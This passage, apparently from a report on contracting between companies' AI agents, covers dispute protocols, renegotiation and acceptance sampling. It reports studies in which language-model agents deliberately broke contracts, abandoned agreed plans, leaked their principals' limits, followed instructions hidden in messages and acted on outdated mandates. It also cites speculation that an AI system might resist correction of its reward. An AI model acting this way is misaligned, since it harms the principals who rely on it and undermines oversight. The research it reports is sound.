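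Several actions can pass this test. Correcting the category list would have saved batch six, and so would having the supplier's agent check it. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) looks for the earliest decisive step, which here was the retailer's. It does this without replaying the job, by having an AI model read the log and estimate which correction would have changed the result. Human judgments are not a reliable standard for checking these estimates, because people often disagree about which agent caused a failure. Even a perfect answer would establish only the cause. If the contract required the supplier to check the retailer's data, the supplier could be in breach even though the retailer made the first mistake.

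### What code can establish and what needs judgement

Stone's draft dispute protocol, ADRP, divides complaints into those that software can decide from the signed record and those that need an arbitrator. The examples below apply its two lists to the labelling deal:

| Complaint | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The log's hashes or signatures are invalid | Code | Entry 15 no longer matches the hash in entry 16 |
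| The agent acted outside the limits of the order | Code | The supplier's agent bills for an eleventh batch |
| The agent's authority had expired or its principal had revoked it | Code | The retailer's agent extends the order on day 15 |
| The timestamps are in an impossible order | Code | The retailer accepts batch six before its delivery |
| Data from an outside source contradicts the signed record | Code | The file store shows no upload at the time the supplier signed for |
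| The delivery fails the acceptance criteria | Arbitrator | Only 182 of 200 labels are correct |
| The criteria are missing, vague or contradictory | Arbitrator | The order asks for "accurate labels" |
| The delivery is late | Arbitrator, or code if the order states the deadline | Batch six arrives on day seven |
| The delivery meets the criteria but does not suit the buyer's purpose | Arbitrator | The labels are correct, but the categories are too broad for the retailer's search page |

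The complaining party must choose one of these grounds. Under Stone's rules, software must reclassify or reject the complaint if the evidence doesn't fit the chosen ground, for example if someone alleges an invalid signature but submits only a written grievance about quality.

The draft lets code close a dispute when every automatic check passes, presumably in the supplier's favour, but a failed check goes to an arbitrator, even if it only involves counting 182 correct labels, which a program can easily do. There is a good case for this difference, because a faulty test could otherwise cost hundreds of suppliers money before anyone looked at it.

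Code can establish less than the first five rows might suggest. Nobody should rely on an entry with an invalid signature, but the cause could be a damaged file as easily as a forgery, and the supplier may have delivered the batch anyway. A program can prove that batch six arrived on day seven but may have no record that the retailer's server was down on day six. The parties can make these checks more reliable by listing the excuses software should check for, such as an outage notice from a named provider, and by giving the late party a few hours to respond before the log records a breach.

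Better records would not remove disputes over what an agreement means. Stone reports that around 40% of cases on Kleros, an online service in which panels of users decide disputes, are about an ambiguous specification rather than whether someone did what they claimed. The draft gives no source for the figure, and cases on Kleros may differ from those between companies' agents.

### ContractSim: how often agents break contracts

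If agents almost always tried to keep their contracts, the retailer could assume that a missing batch had an innocent explanation. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using a simulation called ContractSim.

In the main version, a customer with $200 orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer, who makes them from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. The contract runs for eleven weeks, alternating between six payments and five deliveries. In the hardest conditions, each ingredient's price is randomly one of two values, as little as half of an ingredient order arrives, and up to two units of each leftover ingredient spoil. Only the caterer sees these events, so a customer who receives two pizzas too few can't tell whether the caterer had bad luck or chose to spend less on mozzarella. After signing, the agents cannot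 exchange messages, renegotiate or obtain refunds. If one side breaches the contract, the other may stop performing, but nobody enforces anything else.

Language models first negotiated their own contracts, reaching agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. Some of these contracts were likely to fail from the start, so some later breaches would have resulted from careless promises. A supplier that planned well and meant to comply could fulfil the average contract with 90% probability, but only 77.4% of the contracts reached the 95% level that Sajja and colleagues treat as reliable. About 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal would have. None included terms for what should happen after a shortfall unless the instructions prompted the agents to add them.

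To study performance separately, Sajja and colleagues generated 180 contracts. These covered six sets of conditions, five levels of difficulty and six combinations of clauses for handling shortfalls. They also computed three model strategies:

- The *rational complier* picks the most profitable plan that has at least a 95% chance of keeping the contract, or the safest plan if none is that reliable. It continues whatever the other side does.
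- The *rational conditional complier* does the same until the other side breaks the contract, then stops.
- The *rational exploiter* pays or delivers nothing from the start.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played both roles against all three strategies. Including games between the strategies, there were 4,860 games in total. The next table gives the results against the conditional complier, which never deliberately breaks a contract unless the other side has already done so. The customer's result is its remaining money plus the value it placed on the food.

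| | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Conditional complier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer broke the contract first | 27.2% | 44.4% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Customer's average result | $347 | $356 | $366 | $344 |
| Supplier broke the contract first | 41.7% | 16.1% | 28.9% | 2.8% |
| Supplier's average profit | $54 | $41 | $55 | $49 |

The conditional complier's 2.8% breach rate as a supplier is a rough measure of how often bad luck causes a breach, since the strategy aimed to comply. The language models' rates were roughly six to fifteen times as high.

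GPT-5.6 Sol usually paid on time until all the food had arrived, then withheld the last payment. As a customer, it met its obligations in 83% of payment weeks before any breach by the supplier. A supplier that looked only at the share of payments made on time might consider GPT-5.6 Sol fairly reliable, although it broke nine contracts in ten. In one game where Claude Opus 5 was the supplier, the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. The agent worked out that it would lose less money by giving up those payments than by finishing the job, so it stopped delivering.

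Sajja and colleagues then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, classify the first breach in each game from the agent's reasoning and its history of orders and payments. On average across the three models, it judged 93.6% of the customers' breaches deliberate and the rest misreadings of the contract. For suppliers, the averages were 55.6% deliberate, 35.6% failures of planning and 8.8% misreadings. The suppliers' breaches varied widely by model, with 89.3% of Claude Opus 5's judged deliberate and 65.5% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's put down to poor planning. Better stock control would help a supplier's agent that runs out of tomatoes, but not one that has decided not to buy any.

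This classification is preliminary. Claude Opus 5.5 made it in a single pass, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning to classify. The classification also relied on private reasoning that a real counterparty would rarely see.

Across the conditions with random events, the agents broke contracts about as often when a careful supplier had a 95% chance of success as when it had a 55% chance, so the difficulty of the contracts does not explain the results. Clauses that allowed substitutions or let a shortfall roll over to the next delivery also did not help much.

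The wording or the size of the sums may have had some effect on how often models broke the contract first. Sajja and colleagues kept the rules and probabilities of the catering game but changed the setting to hotel cleaning, with amounts 100 times as large, and to AI hosting, with amounts 1,000 times as large. Averaged over both roles and all three opponents, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32% of catering games, 44% of cleaning games and 57% of hosting games. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also rose, from 58% to 70%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash's changed little.

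The models mostly recognised breaches by others, but not always quickly. As a supplier to a customer who paid nothing from the start, GPT-5.6 Sol never spent anything. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost an average of $11 on ingredients, and Claude Opus 5 lost almost $20, which was all its starting capital in some versions of the game.

### Did the agents only follow instructions?

The agents had instructions to maximise their utility or profit, but none to be honest. After the last delivery, a customer had nothing to lose by keeping its money. One could argue that an agent that withheld the final payment did exactly what its instructions required, and that the fault lies with whoever wrote them.

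Two further experiments partly support this objection. In one, the agents were also instructed not to break the contract unless the other side had, and to plan ahead so that they would not be forced to. In the other, the agents were warned that a breach could lose them future contracts with the same partner. These additions cut the rate of first breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1%, so the high rates in the main experiment do not show that the models cheat regardless of their instructions.

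Sajja and colleagues defend their standard by arguing that it is rational to commit to keeping contracts, since otherwise nobody would agree to make one. This argument is less convincing for the agents in these games. Each started with a contract already in place and had no future partner to persuade, so it gained nothing from a reputation for reliability. Wyse and colleagues note that agents outside the laboratory may be in a similar position, because their operators can start and stop them at will.

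However, the objection does little to help a counterparty. The retailer cannot read the instructions of the supplier's agent, and "get us the best result" is a natural thing for a company to write. Companies may also be reluctant to add a rule against breach, because it costs them money. Much of the language models' advantage had come from breaking contracts. With both additions in place, customers' results fell towards the conditional complier's, and suppliers earned substantially less than it did.

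The practical response is to find the points in an agreement where a party would gain by breaching, and protect those first. The $800 in escrow protects the final payment, since the retailer no longer holds the money when batch ten arrives. It gives less protection against a supplier that stops when its costs rise, so that risk needs a bond or another penalty.

### Commitments that agents abandon without warning

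Agents also break commitments when they gain nothing by it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, pairs of agents shared a stock of materials, such as wood and stone, that each needed for its own projects. Each agent sent up to five messages, and then both submitted their purchases at the same time. If their combined purchases exceeded the stock, neither scored anything in that round.

Three models played 2,880 rounds in all. An AI judge found that an agent had abandoned a publicly stated plan without warning in 17.1% of rounds, and in 41.7% of the rounds in which the agents asked for too much. Two patterns recurred in the transcripts. Sometimes an agent proposed a split, then worked out a new one in its private notes without referring to its proposal. In other cases, the partner accepted a plan but the proposer switched to a purchase that offered it a higher score. Only the second looks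 like a deliberate breach, but in both cases the partner sees only an order that doesn't match the plan.

For one pair of models, the experimenters described each agent's projects to the other before the conversation. The share of rounds in which the judge found mistaken beliefs about the partner fell from 37.5% to 1%, but the share in which it found abandoned plans barely changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%.

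The suggested explanation is that agents don't reliably recall an agreement as a limit on what they do next. If so, showing an agent the accepted terms immediately before it acts should help, but the experiment did not test this. It also could not fully separate forgetting from self-interest. The models were small or mid-sized. The percentages are approximate because the judge agreed only moderately with human readers about most labels on a sample of 40 rounds.

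Software that checks an agent's actions against its spending limits could also check them against its existing commitments. If the supplier's agent is about to accept a second job that would use up day six, its own software can flag the conflict in time to ask the retailer for a change.

### How often an honest supplier fails the test

Even a supplier that exceeds the 95% standard can fail a sample check by chance. If its true accuracy is 96%, samples of 200 labels will contain 8 errors on average, but some will contain more than the 10 that the agreement allows.

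If errors are independent of one another, the chance of exactly *k* errors is

C(200, *k*) × 0.04^*k* × 0.96^(200 − *k*),

where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* labels out of 200. Adding up the results for *k* from 0 to 10 gives 0.82. The supplier therefore passes 82% of the time and fails 18% of the time. The chance that it passes all ten batches is 0.82 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 14%, which leaves an 86% chance of at least one failure.

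The supplier can expect 1.8 of its ten batches to fail. If a rejected batch counts as a missing one, each failure costs the supplier the $80 payment and $40 from its bond. That averages $216 over the whole order and would reduce its expected gain from $300 to $84. If the retailer placed 500 such orders, its software would reject about 900 batches from suppliers that were all better than the standard.

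The firms could use a larger sample or add a tolerance band, a range of results just below the pass mark that does not count as a failure. The next table compares these changes and shows how often each rule lets through work from suppliers that are below standard.

| Rule | 96% accurate: fails a batch | 96% accurate: fails at least one of ten | 94% accurate: passes a batch | 90% accurate: passes a batch |
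|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 errors in 200 | 18% | 86% | 34% | 0.8% |
| At most 50 errors in 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| At most 14 errors in 200 | 1.5% | 14% | 78% | 9% |
| 11 to 14 errors in 200 lead to a second sample of 200, with at most 10 errors | 4.5% | 37% | 49% | 0.9% |

The larger sample is the only change that improves every column, but someone has to find the correct answer for 1,000 labels in each batch. Accepting up to 14 errors takes no extra work and nearly eliminates false alarms. However, it also passes more than three-quarters of the batches from a supplier slightly below standard.

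Using the band to trigger a second sample is a reasonable compromise. It reduces false alarms about as much as the larger sample does, and the 96% supplier needs a second test for only about one batch in six. The second sample barely helps a supplier with 90% accuracy, but one with 94% accuracy passes about half the time. The retailer should commit to the answers for both samples in advance and draw the second only when the rule requires it. If it could test the same batch five times with fresh samples and choose which result to report, it would have a 63% chance of getting at least one failed test from the 96% supplier.

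The firms can also use different evidence for different decisions. One sample may be enough to decide whether to pay for a batch, but ten give a much better idea of whether the supplier is keeping its promise about accuracy. Across ten batches, the retailer checks 2,000 labels, and the 5% standard allows 100 errors. A supplier with 96% accuracy would exceed that only about 1% of the time, so more than 100 errors is much stronger evidence of a breach than one bad batch.

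All these figures depend on errors being independent, which may not be true of an AI model. If the supplier's agent misunderstands one type of product, it will make more errors on that type, and a batch with many such products could fail badly even though overall accuracy is still 96%. The retailer should therefore check which labels were wrong as well as how many. If eleven errors are scattered across the catalogue, they may well be due to chance. Errors concentrated on one type of product suggest a misunderstanding, which the two firms could correct before the next batch.

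## Changing an agreement that is under way

If the supplier's agent has misunderstood one type of product, the two firms may need to add a definition to their agreement halfway through the order. Other changes start outside the agreement, such as a jump in computing prices or a redesign of the retailer's catalogue. The firms can then keep the old terms, agree on new ones or end the agreement, and their choice depends largely on what they signed at the start.

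### Why contracts have gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. The paper lists several reasons for such gaps. People fail to foresee some events and decide that others are not worth the cost of drafting. Extra terms also give the parties more to argue about, and some would be pointless because no court could check the facts at a reasonable cost. Parties may also leave a gap deliberately, because they expect to know more later or because raising a risk would reveal private information.

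Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, concentrate on facts that a court can't check. Two firms may both know that the labelling has become much harder, yet be unable to define "much harder" in advance in a way an outsider could confirm. They can partly make up for this by including a procedure for revising the price as each side learns more about its costs and benefits. But the two parties can always agree to replace the contract, which limits what any such procedure can achieve.

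Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply these ideas to the relationship between a designer and an AI system. They compare the system's reward function, the score it works to maximise, to a contract that cannot cover everything. A robot that earns its reward only by moving boxes across a room will ignore a vase in its path. A hired worker would walk round the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to her contract. Two companies' agents are somewhere between the robot and the worker, because a court may read implied terms into the labelling agreement, but nothing guarantees that either agent will act on them.

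### Hold-up between agents

A gap is most dangerous when one side has already spent money on the deal. Suppose the supplier pays $60 before the first batch to adapt its software to the retailer's categories, and this work is useless for other customers. If the retailer can reopen the price afterwards, it can offer $52 a batch. Each batch costs the supplier $50, so accepting earns it $20 over ten batches after those costs, while refusing earns it nothing. The supplier accepts and ends up $40 worse off than if it had never taken the order. A supplier that foresees this will not adapt its software, even though both firms would have gained.

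*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with language models instructed to maximise their principals' profits. The seller's agent decided whether to pay to adapt a product to the buyer. Some contracts gave the buyer an option, which is a right, but not a duty, to buy at a fixed price. The option protected the seller's investment in every game when the contract ruled out renegotiation, and in no game when the parties could renegotiate.

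For this to work, the fixed price must be higher than both the production cost and the generic product's value to the buyer, but lower than the adapted product's value. If generic labels were worth $65 a batch to the retailer and adapted ones $120, a price of $80 would work. The retailer would buy only adapted labels, and the supplier would earn $30 on each batch. If renegotiation were possible, the retailer could choose not to use its option and offer $52 again.

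The agents' decisions to invest and to buy matched what game theory predicts for perfectly calculating players. When the experimenters changed the numbers so that the theory predicted the opposite choice, the agents switched too. But the game was a simplified, one-off deal, and a buyer that wanted repeat orders might have had more reason to treat the seller well. The parties must also be able to commit to ruling out changes, which is difficult because courts generally let two willing parties change their contract even if the contract forbids it. Escrow software that accepts no amendments could enforce the commitment, but it would also block changes that both sides want.

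### After batch four, the supplier's cost rises to $95

Suppose the supplier has delivered four batches when its cost rises from $50 to $95 a batch. At a price of $80, it would lose $15 on each of the remaining six, or $90 in total. Finishing the order still benefits the two firms together, because each batch is worth $120 to the retailer, for a joint gain of $25 a batch, or $150 in total.

Whether the price changes depends on what the supplier would owe if it stopped. If it can stop without owing anything, it will refuse any price below $95, and the retailer would pay up to $120 rather than go without, so any price in between suits both. But if the supplier would owe the retailer's lost gain of $40 a batch, stopping would cost it $240 in total. Delivering at $80 would lose it only $90, so it would do better to deliver, and the retailer has no reason to reopen the price.

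The same reasoning works for other amounts. If the supplier owes *d* dollars for each missing batch, it will accept any price above 95 − *d*. The retailer will accept any price below 120 − *d*, because it would receive *d* if the supplier left. Once *d* exceeds $15, leaving costs more than delivering at $80, and a threat to leave is empty. The following table assumes that the firms split the gain from a new price equally:

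| Owed per missing batch | Supplier's choice without a new price | Prices both would accept | Resulting price | Retailer's gain on six batches | Supplier's gain on six batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Leave | $95 to $120 | $107.50 | $75 | $75 |
| $10 | Leave and pay $60 | $85 to $110 | $97.50 | $135 | $15 |
| $40 | Deliver and lose $90 | No change needed | $80 | $240 | −$90 |

The two gains add up to $150 in every row, so the original terms affect only how the firms split that total. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also conclude from earlier economic work that the first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the next. They suggest, more speculatively, that this could apply to a powerful AI system whose designer later finds a mistake in its reward function. The system might resist the correction unless the designer "bought out" its old goal, and the original reward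 would affect how much the designer had to offer.

The labelling agreement includes a $40 bond for each missing batch, so the supplier has no leverage. The retailer might still choose to pay more, because a supplier that loses $15 on every batch has a reason to do the cheapest work that passes the test and may run out of money before batch ten. Without the bond, the retailer's alternatives would still limit the price. If another firm could deliver the same labels for $100, the retailer would not pay the supplier more than that.

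### How to amend the agreement

Suppose instead that the firms had left out the bond and their agents are about to settle on $107.50. They could make the change as follows:

1. The supplier's agent sends a signed notice that it wants a new price. Until the firms agree on one, the old terms stay in force and the supplier still owes batch five at $80.
2. It attaches evidence of the change, preferably something that the retailer's agent can confirm independently, such as the computing provider's published price list.
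3. Each agent fetches its current mandate and checks its authority. The retailer's agent may spend $1,000 in total and has committed $320 to the first four batches, so it can offer at most $113.33 for each of the other six. The supplier's agent may still accept $70, which now loses money, so its principal should raise that limit before bargaining starts.
4. One agent proposes the exact change, with a time at which the proposal expires.
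5. The other agent accepts by signing the same text, or asks a person to do so if its mandate requires human approval. Silence should count as refusal, since an unanswered message is weak evidence that a firm agreed to pay more.
6. Both agents sign version 2 of the agreement, which contains the hash of version 1 and states that it replaces it. The six new batches will cost $645 and the escrow holds $480, so the retailer deposits another $165.
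7. Version 2 also covers work in progress. The first four batches, and any complaints about them, stay under version 1. Batch five falls under version 2 even if the supplier has already started it.

If version 1 stayed active alongside version 2, the log would show that the supplier owed six batches under each. The software should release the old commitments and create the new ones in a single step. Each later delivery should also be labeled with its version, because other instances of the retailer's agent may still use the old text and try to pay $80. An AP2 mandate that the retailer's agent signed for the original order would not cover the higher price, because the hash of the offer would no longer match.

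### An older standard for renegotiation

Developers of shared computing services faced a similar problem before language-model agents existed. Their standard for service agreements, WS-Agreement, allowed only one round of negotiation, in which one side made an offer and the other accepted or rejected it, according to *WS-Agreement Negotiation*, the documentation for WSAG4J, a program that implements the standard. *WS-Agreement Version Negotiation 1.0* (Waeldrich, 2010) is a draft extension that allows counter-offers and changes to existing agreements. The specification was published in October 2011, according to StandICT.eu's *WS-Agreement Negotiation Version 1.0*.

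In the draft's example, a customer asks for 128 computers with 8 GB of memory each. The provider can't supply them all, so it offers 96 of that kind and 32 with 6 GB, at a lower price. If the customer later needs more or fewer computers, it can start a renegotiation. Each offer carries an expiry time, a reference to the offer it answers and one of four states:

| State | Meaning | Labelling agreement |
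|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Some terms are still open | Supplier proposes a higher price, amount to be settled |
| Solicited | The reply must be an offer that its sender accepts as it stands, or a rejection | Supplier proposes $107.50 and wants a final answer |
| Accepted | All terms are settled, but nobody is bound yet | Retailer agrees to $107.50 |
| Rejected | Nobody may create an agreement from this offer | Retailer refuses and may give its reason |

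An accepted offer does not bind anyone until the parties create the new agreement in a separate step. This gives both firms time for a last check of authority, but an agent that reads "accepted" in its ordinary sense could start work at the new price before that price is binding.

Once the parties create the new agreement, the status of the original must change to "Completed". If each side keeps its own copy, both copies must change. This prevents two versions from running at once, but "Completed" is misleading for an order with four batches delivered and six outstanding. "Superseded" would be clearer to anyone who later checks how reliable the supplier was. The draft also leaves out compensation, so the parties would have to decide what a firm owes if it wants a change and can't get one.

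Under Stone's rule, deals already under way keep their original arbitration terms. This stops a supplier that expects to lose a dispute over batch four from switching to a friendlier panel first. But if the firms record version 2 as a new transaction, a complaint about batches four and five could fall under two sets of arbitration terms. The amendment should therefore state which set applies to a dispute that spans both versions.

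### Threats and endless reopening

A supplier whose cost is still $50 can send the same message as one whose cost has risen to $95. The first supplier would lose $30 a batch if it carried out its threat to leave, but the retailer can't see that. The threat is most effective just before the retailer needs the labels, when finding another supplier would take too long. Common-law courts may set aside a change that one side obtained through improper economic pressure, but that remedy comes too late to be much help with an $800 order. Independent evidence and a bond can help earlier. The evidence exposes a false claim, and the bond makes leaving unattractive even if the claim is true.

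*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) uses SovereignNegotiation-Bench to test agents that negotiate for a person over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The other side follows fixed rules and uses one of seven tactics. Across 17 openly available models, a false deadline or an invented legal limit made almost no difference to how often agents failed their principals. A very low opening offer reduced the success rate by 7 percentage points, and stonewalling reduced it by 9. The most damaging tactic was hiding an instruction in a message, such as to accept the offer or reveal a passport number, which reduced it by 12. Software should therefore treat every renegotiation message as untrusted text.

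Agents can also harm their principals by telling the other side the worst terms the principal would accept. The models did this in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Liu measured the effect with a simple rule-based agent, which normally secured 70% of the best possible gain. Adding one sentence that revealed its limit reduced its gain to zero. The simulated opponent always exploits such a sentence, so it is harsher than most real ones. Even so, a supplier's agent that writes "we can't go below $95" is unlikely to get $107.50.

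A party could also keep reopening negotiations, since sending a proposal takes an agent almost no effort. The supplier's agent could ask for a higher price before every batch and hope that the retailer's agent eventually gives in. Waeldrich's draft lets the parties limit the number of rounds in a negotiation and how long it lasts, but not how often they start one. The labelling agreement could add that a party may reopen the price only if a named cost has changed by at least 10%, and only once for each change.

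### Agents that work from old instructions

Principals change their minds during negotiations as well as afterwards. In 30% of the situations in SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the principal sets a stricter limit at the third turn. Of the agreements agents reached after such an update, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. About 2% more failed both limits, so 15% in total failed the new one.

In the server hardware case, the buyer's agent had read its limit only once. The agents in Liu's test could see the new limit, but some still settled on terms that only the old one allowed. The rule-based agent had the same information and never made this mistake, so a program can catch the mistake by fetching the mandate again immediately before the agent signs and blocking any agreement the mandate doesn't allow. Liu tried a similar check on only one model, where it removed nearly all agreements that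 lacked the principal's approval. It did not stop agents from revealing confidential facts, because it did not inspect their messages.

The 13% figure comes from invented consumer negotiations. The tests included no frontier models, and the models' step-by-step reasoning was switched off or set low. The limit also changed before any agreement existed. An agent renegotiating an order already under way has more outdated information that could confuse it, including the first contract, its own earlier offers and perhaps several versions of its mandate.

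### Clauses for foreseeable events

The firms could have avoided bargaining over the supplier's cost if their agreement had included a clause covering it. One advantage of such a clause is that the firms write it before they know which of them it will favour. Software can apply it without giving either agent a chance to threaten the other, and the principals can approve the consequences in advance.

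A poorly designed clause can still cause a deal to be cancelled. If the clause let the supplier pass on its whole cost increase of $45, the price would rise to $125 and the retailer would do better to cancel. If they shared the increase equally, the price would be $102.50, which both would accept. The clause would also need to name a source for the cost, since the supplier could otherwise report any figure it liked.

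Renegotiation can deal with events that nobody foresaw, and it lets the firms set new terms once they know the actual cost. But it leaves whichever side has already invested vulnerable, and it works only if both agents have the authority to agree to the change. Wyse and colleagues mention economists' speculation that AI agents could drastically lower the cost of making agreements. That would make it cheaper both to write more clauses and to renegotiate later, so it isn't a reason to prefer either approach.

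There is little direct evidence about how agents choose between writing clauses in advance and renegotiating later. Sajja and Zimmermann ruled out renegotiation in ContractSim and left the subject to future work. Since their agents left out shortfall clauses unless prompted, a company should not assume that its agent will cover even predictable risks. The hold-up experiment tests renegotiation directly, but only in one kind of game. On present evidence, it makes sense for firms to write clauses for common events that an outsider can confirm, such as a rise in a published price or an outage at a named provider. They can handle other events through an amendment procedure and set a fixed payment for leaving the agreement, so that neither side has to guess how strong its position is.

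### When the meaning of a term has drifted

An agent's reading of an agreement can change even when the text stays the same. If the supplier updates its model after batch four, the new version might classify a camping stove as "kitchenware" where the old one chose "outdoor". *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect and repair such changes.

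Both agents look at the same set of examples and judge whether a term applies to each one, and a shared log records their answers. They may rely on the term for important decisions only if the upper limit on their rate of contradiction is low enough, which in the simulations means at most 5% at 95% confidence. Even two agents that never contradict each other would need at least 52 examples on which both give a definite answer. The agents repeat the test at intervals with fresh examples and drop any term that fails.

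To restore a dropped term, the agent with fewer definite answers on record adopts the other's meaning, and both take the test again. In a simulation with six colour words, disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6% after one agent's usage drifted. Dropping the affected word brought disagreement back to about 2%, but reduced the average number of usable words from 4.4 to 3.5. Renegotiating the word's meaning raised the average to 4.0. Schoenegger and colleagues also tested restricting fine-tuned language models that moderated online content to approved terms, which cut disagreement by 51%.

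The method assumes that agents answer honestly, which is less safe when money depends on the answers. It also favours the agent with the longer record, even if the parties intended a different meaning. A labelling firm that has classified millions of products would nearly always prevail over a retailer's purchasing agent, and could turn its own mistakes into the standard for acceptance. For terms that decide whether a batch passes, the two firms should therefore have any new meaning approved and signed as an amendment, as they would a new price.

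## Filing and running a dispute

Parties sometimes still disagree after every attempt to amend their agreement. Suppose the retailer rejects batch six because only 182 of 200 sampled labels were correct, and the supplier replies that the retailer's answers are wrong. Both firms want the $80 held in escrow for that batch. They need a procedure for making the claim, hearing the other side, deciding the case and moving the money.

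*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) describes a protocol in which agents file claims with an online dispute service. Stone's ADRP lets agents raise an alarm, but only principals can file. Tomašev and colleagues propose treating work as accepted unless the buyer challenges it and puts up a bond. The oldest option is the card chargeback, in which a cardholder asks the bank that issued the card to take a payment back from the merchant. Chargebacks have been used for decades, but card networks designed them for human buyers.

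The first two are Internet-Drafts on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed either of these. A draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it. Kotecha's expired in April 2026, and Stone's current version, from September 2026, runs until March 2027. Both authors work for companies with a commercial interest in the result. Kotecha's company, Consulate, runs the reference service, and Stone's company, SwarmSync, picks the arbitrators who may hear cases under Stone's draft. Stone credits the design to a brainstorming session among AI agents, and the draft requires a 90-day trial before general release.

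| | Agentic Dispute Protocol | ADRP | Google DeepMind proposal | Card chargeback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Agent | Principal | Buyer, human or agent | Cardholder, through a bank |
| Deadline for filing | None fixed | 72 hours up to $1,000; 14 days above | Set in the contract | Set by the card network |
| Cost of filing | None fixed | 10% of the transaction, within limits | Bond that matches the supplier's | Usually none for the cardholder |
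| Who decides | People, AI models or both | AI panel up to $1,000; people above | Software, then a panel | The banks, then the card network |
| Where the money is meanwhile | Depends on the contract | Escrow | Escrow | Often back with the cardholder |
| Appeal | None | One, at 1.5 times the fee | None described | Further rounds between the banks |

ADRP also has a tier for transactions in which payment and delivery happen in a single step. It allows no disputes there.

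### Flags, filings and standing

Standing is the right to bring a dispute in one's own name. Under Kotecha's draft, the retailer's agent files the claim itself. The claim identifies both agents and their companies, the contract, the amount, and the method of resolving disputes that the parties chose earlier, which can be arbitration, mediation, an expert's finding on a technical question, or a combination. The draft's example is a $5,000 claim over a service that took more than 200 milliseconds to respond. A person might never notice such a delay, which is a good argument for letting agents file.

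Under Stone's rules, the retailer's agent can send only a flag, a short signed warning that does not start a case. Stone bases this restriction on US law, under which a software agent carries out a transaction but is not a party to it. After a flag, someone at the retailer has 72 hours to turn it into a filing, or 14 days if the transaction is worth more than $1,000. But the retailer also has a separate 72-hour limit for filing, presumably counted from delivery, so if its agent raises a flag after 70 hours, the retailer has only two hours left to file.

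Requiring a person makes sense when a claim costs money and could damage a business relationship. But if the retailer's software rejected about 900 batches across 500 orders, as in the sampling example, nobody could review them all carefully in three days. Stone allows a principal to appoint a delegate, such as an outside lawyer or a compliance team, whose filings count as the principal's own. The draft does not require the delegate to be a person, so a company could perhaps appoint its own agent and avoid human review.

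Once the retailer files and pays the fee, the case passes through six states in the log: filed, assigned, evidence open, under review, ruled and settled. It can also end early as withdrawn or expired.

### Notice and reply

In Kotecha's design, the dispute service notifies the supplier's agent of the claim so that the supplier can defend itself. The agent can admit parts of the claim, deny others, cite an event outside its control or bring a counterclaim. In this case, it might admit that it delivered on day six, deny the 18 errors and demand its $80.

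An agent that can reply can also make expensive admissions, especially if someone hides instructions in a message. Hidden instructions were the most damaging tactic in Liu's negotiation tests. The supplier could reduce the risk by letting its agent deny claims and submit logs but requiring a person to approve any admission.

Stone's draft has no notice or reply message. The supplier responds by submitting evidence, but the draft sets no deadline for doing so. The only time limit that clearly applies at this stage is the one for arbitrators, which is four hours for transactions up to $1,000 and 24 hours for larger ones. Firms that adopt the protocol would have to add a notice and a response period themselves.

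In a chargeback, the cardholder's bank sends the claim to the merchant's bank with a code for the reason, such as fraud or goods that never arrived. The merchant's bank usually takes the money from the merchant at this point. The merchant can accept the loss or contest the claim.

### Evidence

For batch six, both firms need to submit the signed agreement and the log entries for the delivery and the rejection. The retailer should add the 200 correct answers it committed to in advance, and the supplier should identify the answers it thinks are wrong.

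Kotecha requires every item of evidence to carry a hash, a signature and a timestamp from an outside service or a blockchain. The dispute service records each act, from the first filing to payment of the award, in a hash-chained custody log. Because the service may sign the entries itself, both firms should keep the latest hash they have seen, as they would with a delivery log that one side controls.

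In Stone's draft, the evidence forms a hash chain that starts from the last entry in the delivery log, so arbitrators know which version of the log the dispute is about. The draft limits evidence to 20 files and 10 MB in total, which is ample for 200 labels but might not be enough for the labelled product photographs.

Card disputes make less use of such records. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, from a company that sells web-agent software, reports that neither Visa nor Mastercard has a reason code for purchases by agents. Dispute files have no field for the agent's mandate and no category for evidence about how the agent interpreted its limits. One example is a customer whose agent bought a shirt after being told not to buy. The goods arrived as described and the agent used a valid access token, so neither "not received" nor ordinary fraud describes the problem well.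 The merchant may hold a signed AP2 mandate that would settle the question, but has to submit it on a form designed for other kinds of dispute. Visa does require sellers or platforms in this scheme to keep order confirmations for 120 days.

### The ruling and the money

Kotecha requires every panel member to sign the award, which the service issues as both structured data and a PDF. The data can trigger payment from an escrow contract. Without escrow, the panel orders the loser to pay by a deadline, and the winner must rely on the loser to comply.

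Under Stone's draft, a ruling can pay the supplier, refund the buyer or split the money. The arbitrators add a signed entry without deleting or altering the delivery log, and software uses the latest valid ruling. But the draft's code for checking rulings verifies only one arbitrator's signature and credentials, not whether a majority agreed or whether that arbitrator was assigned to the case. If developers copied it unchanged, one approved arbitrator acting alone could redirect the money.

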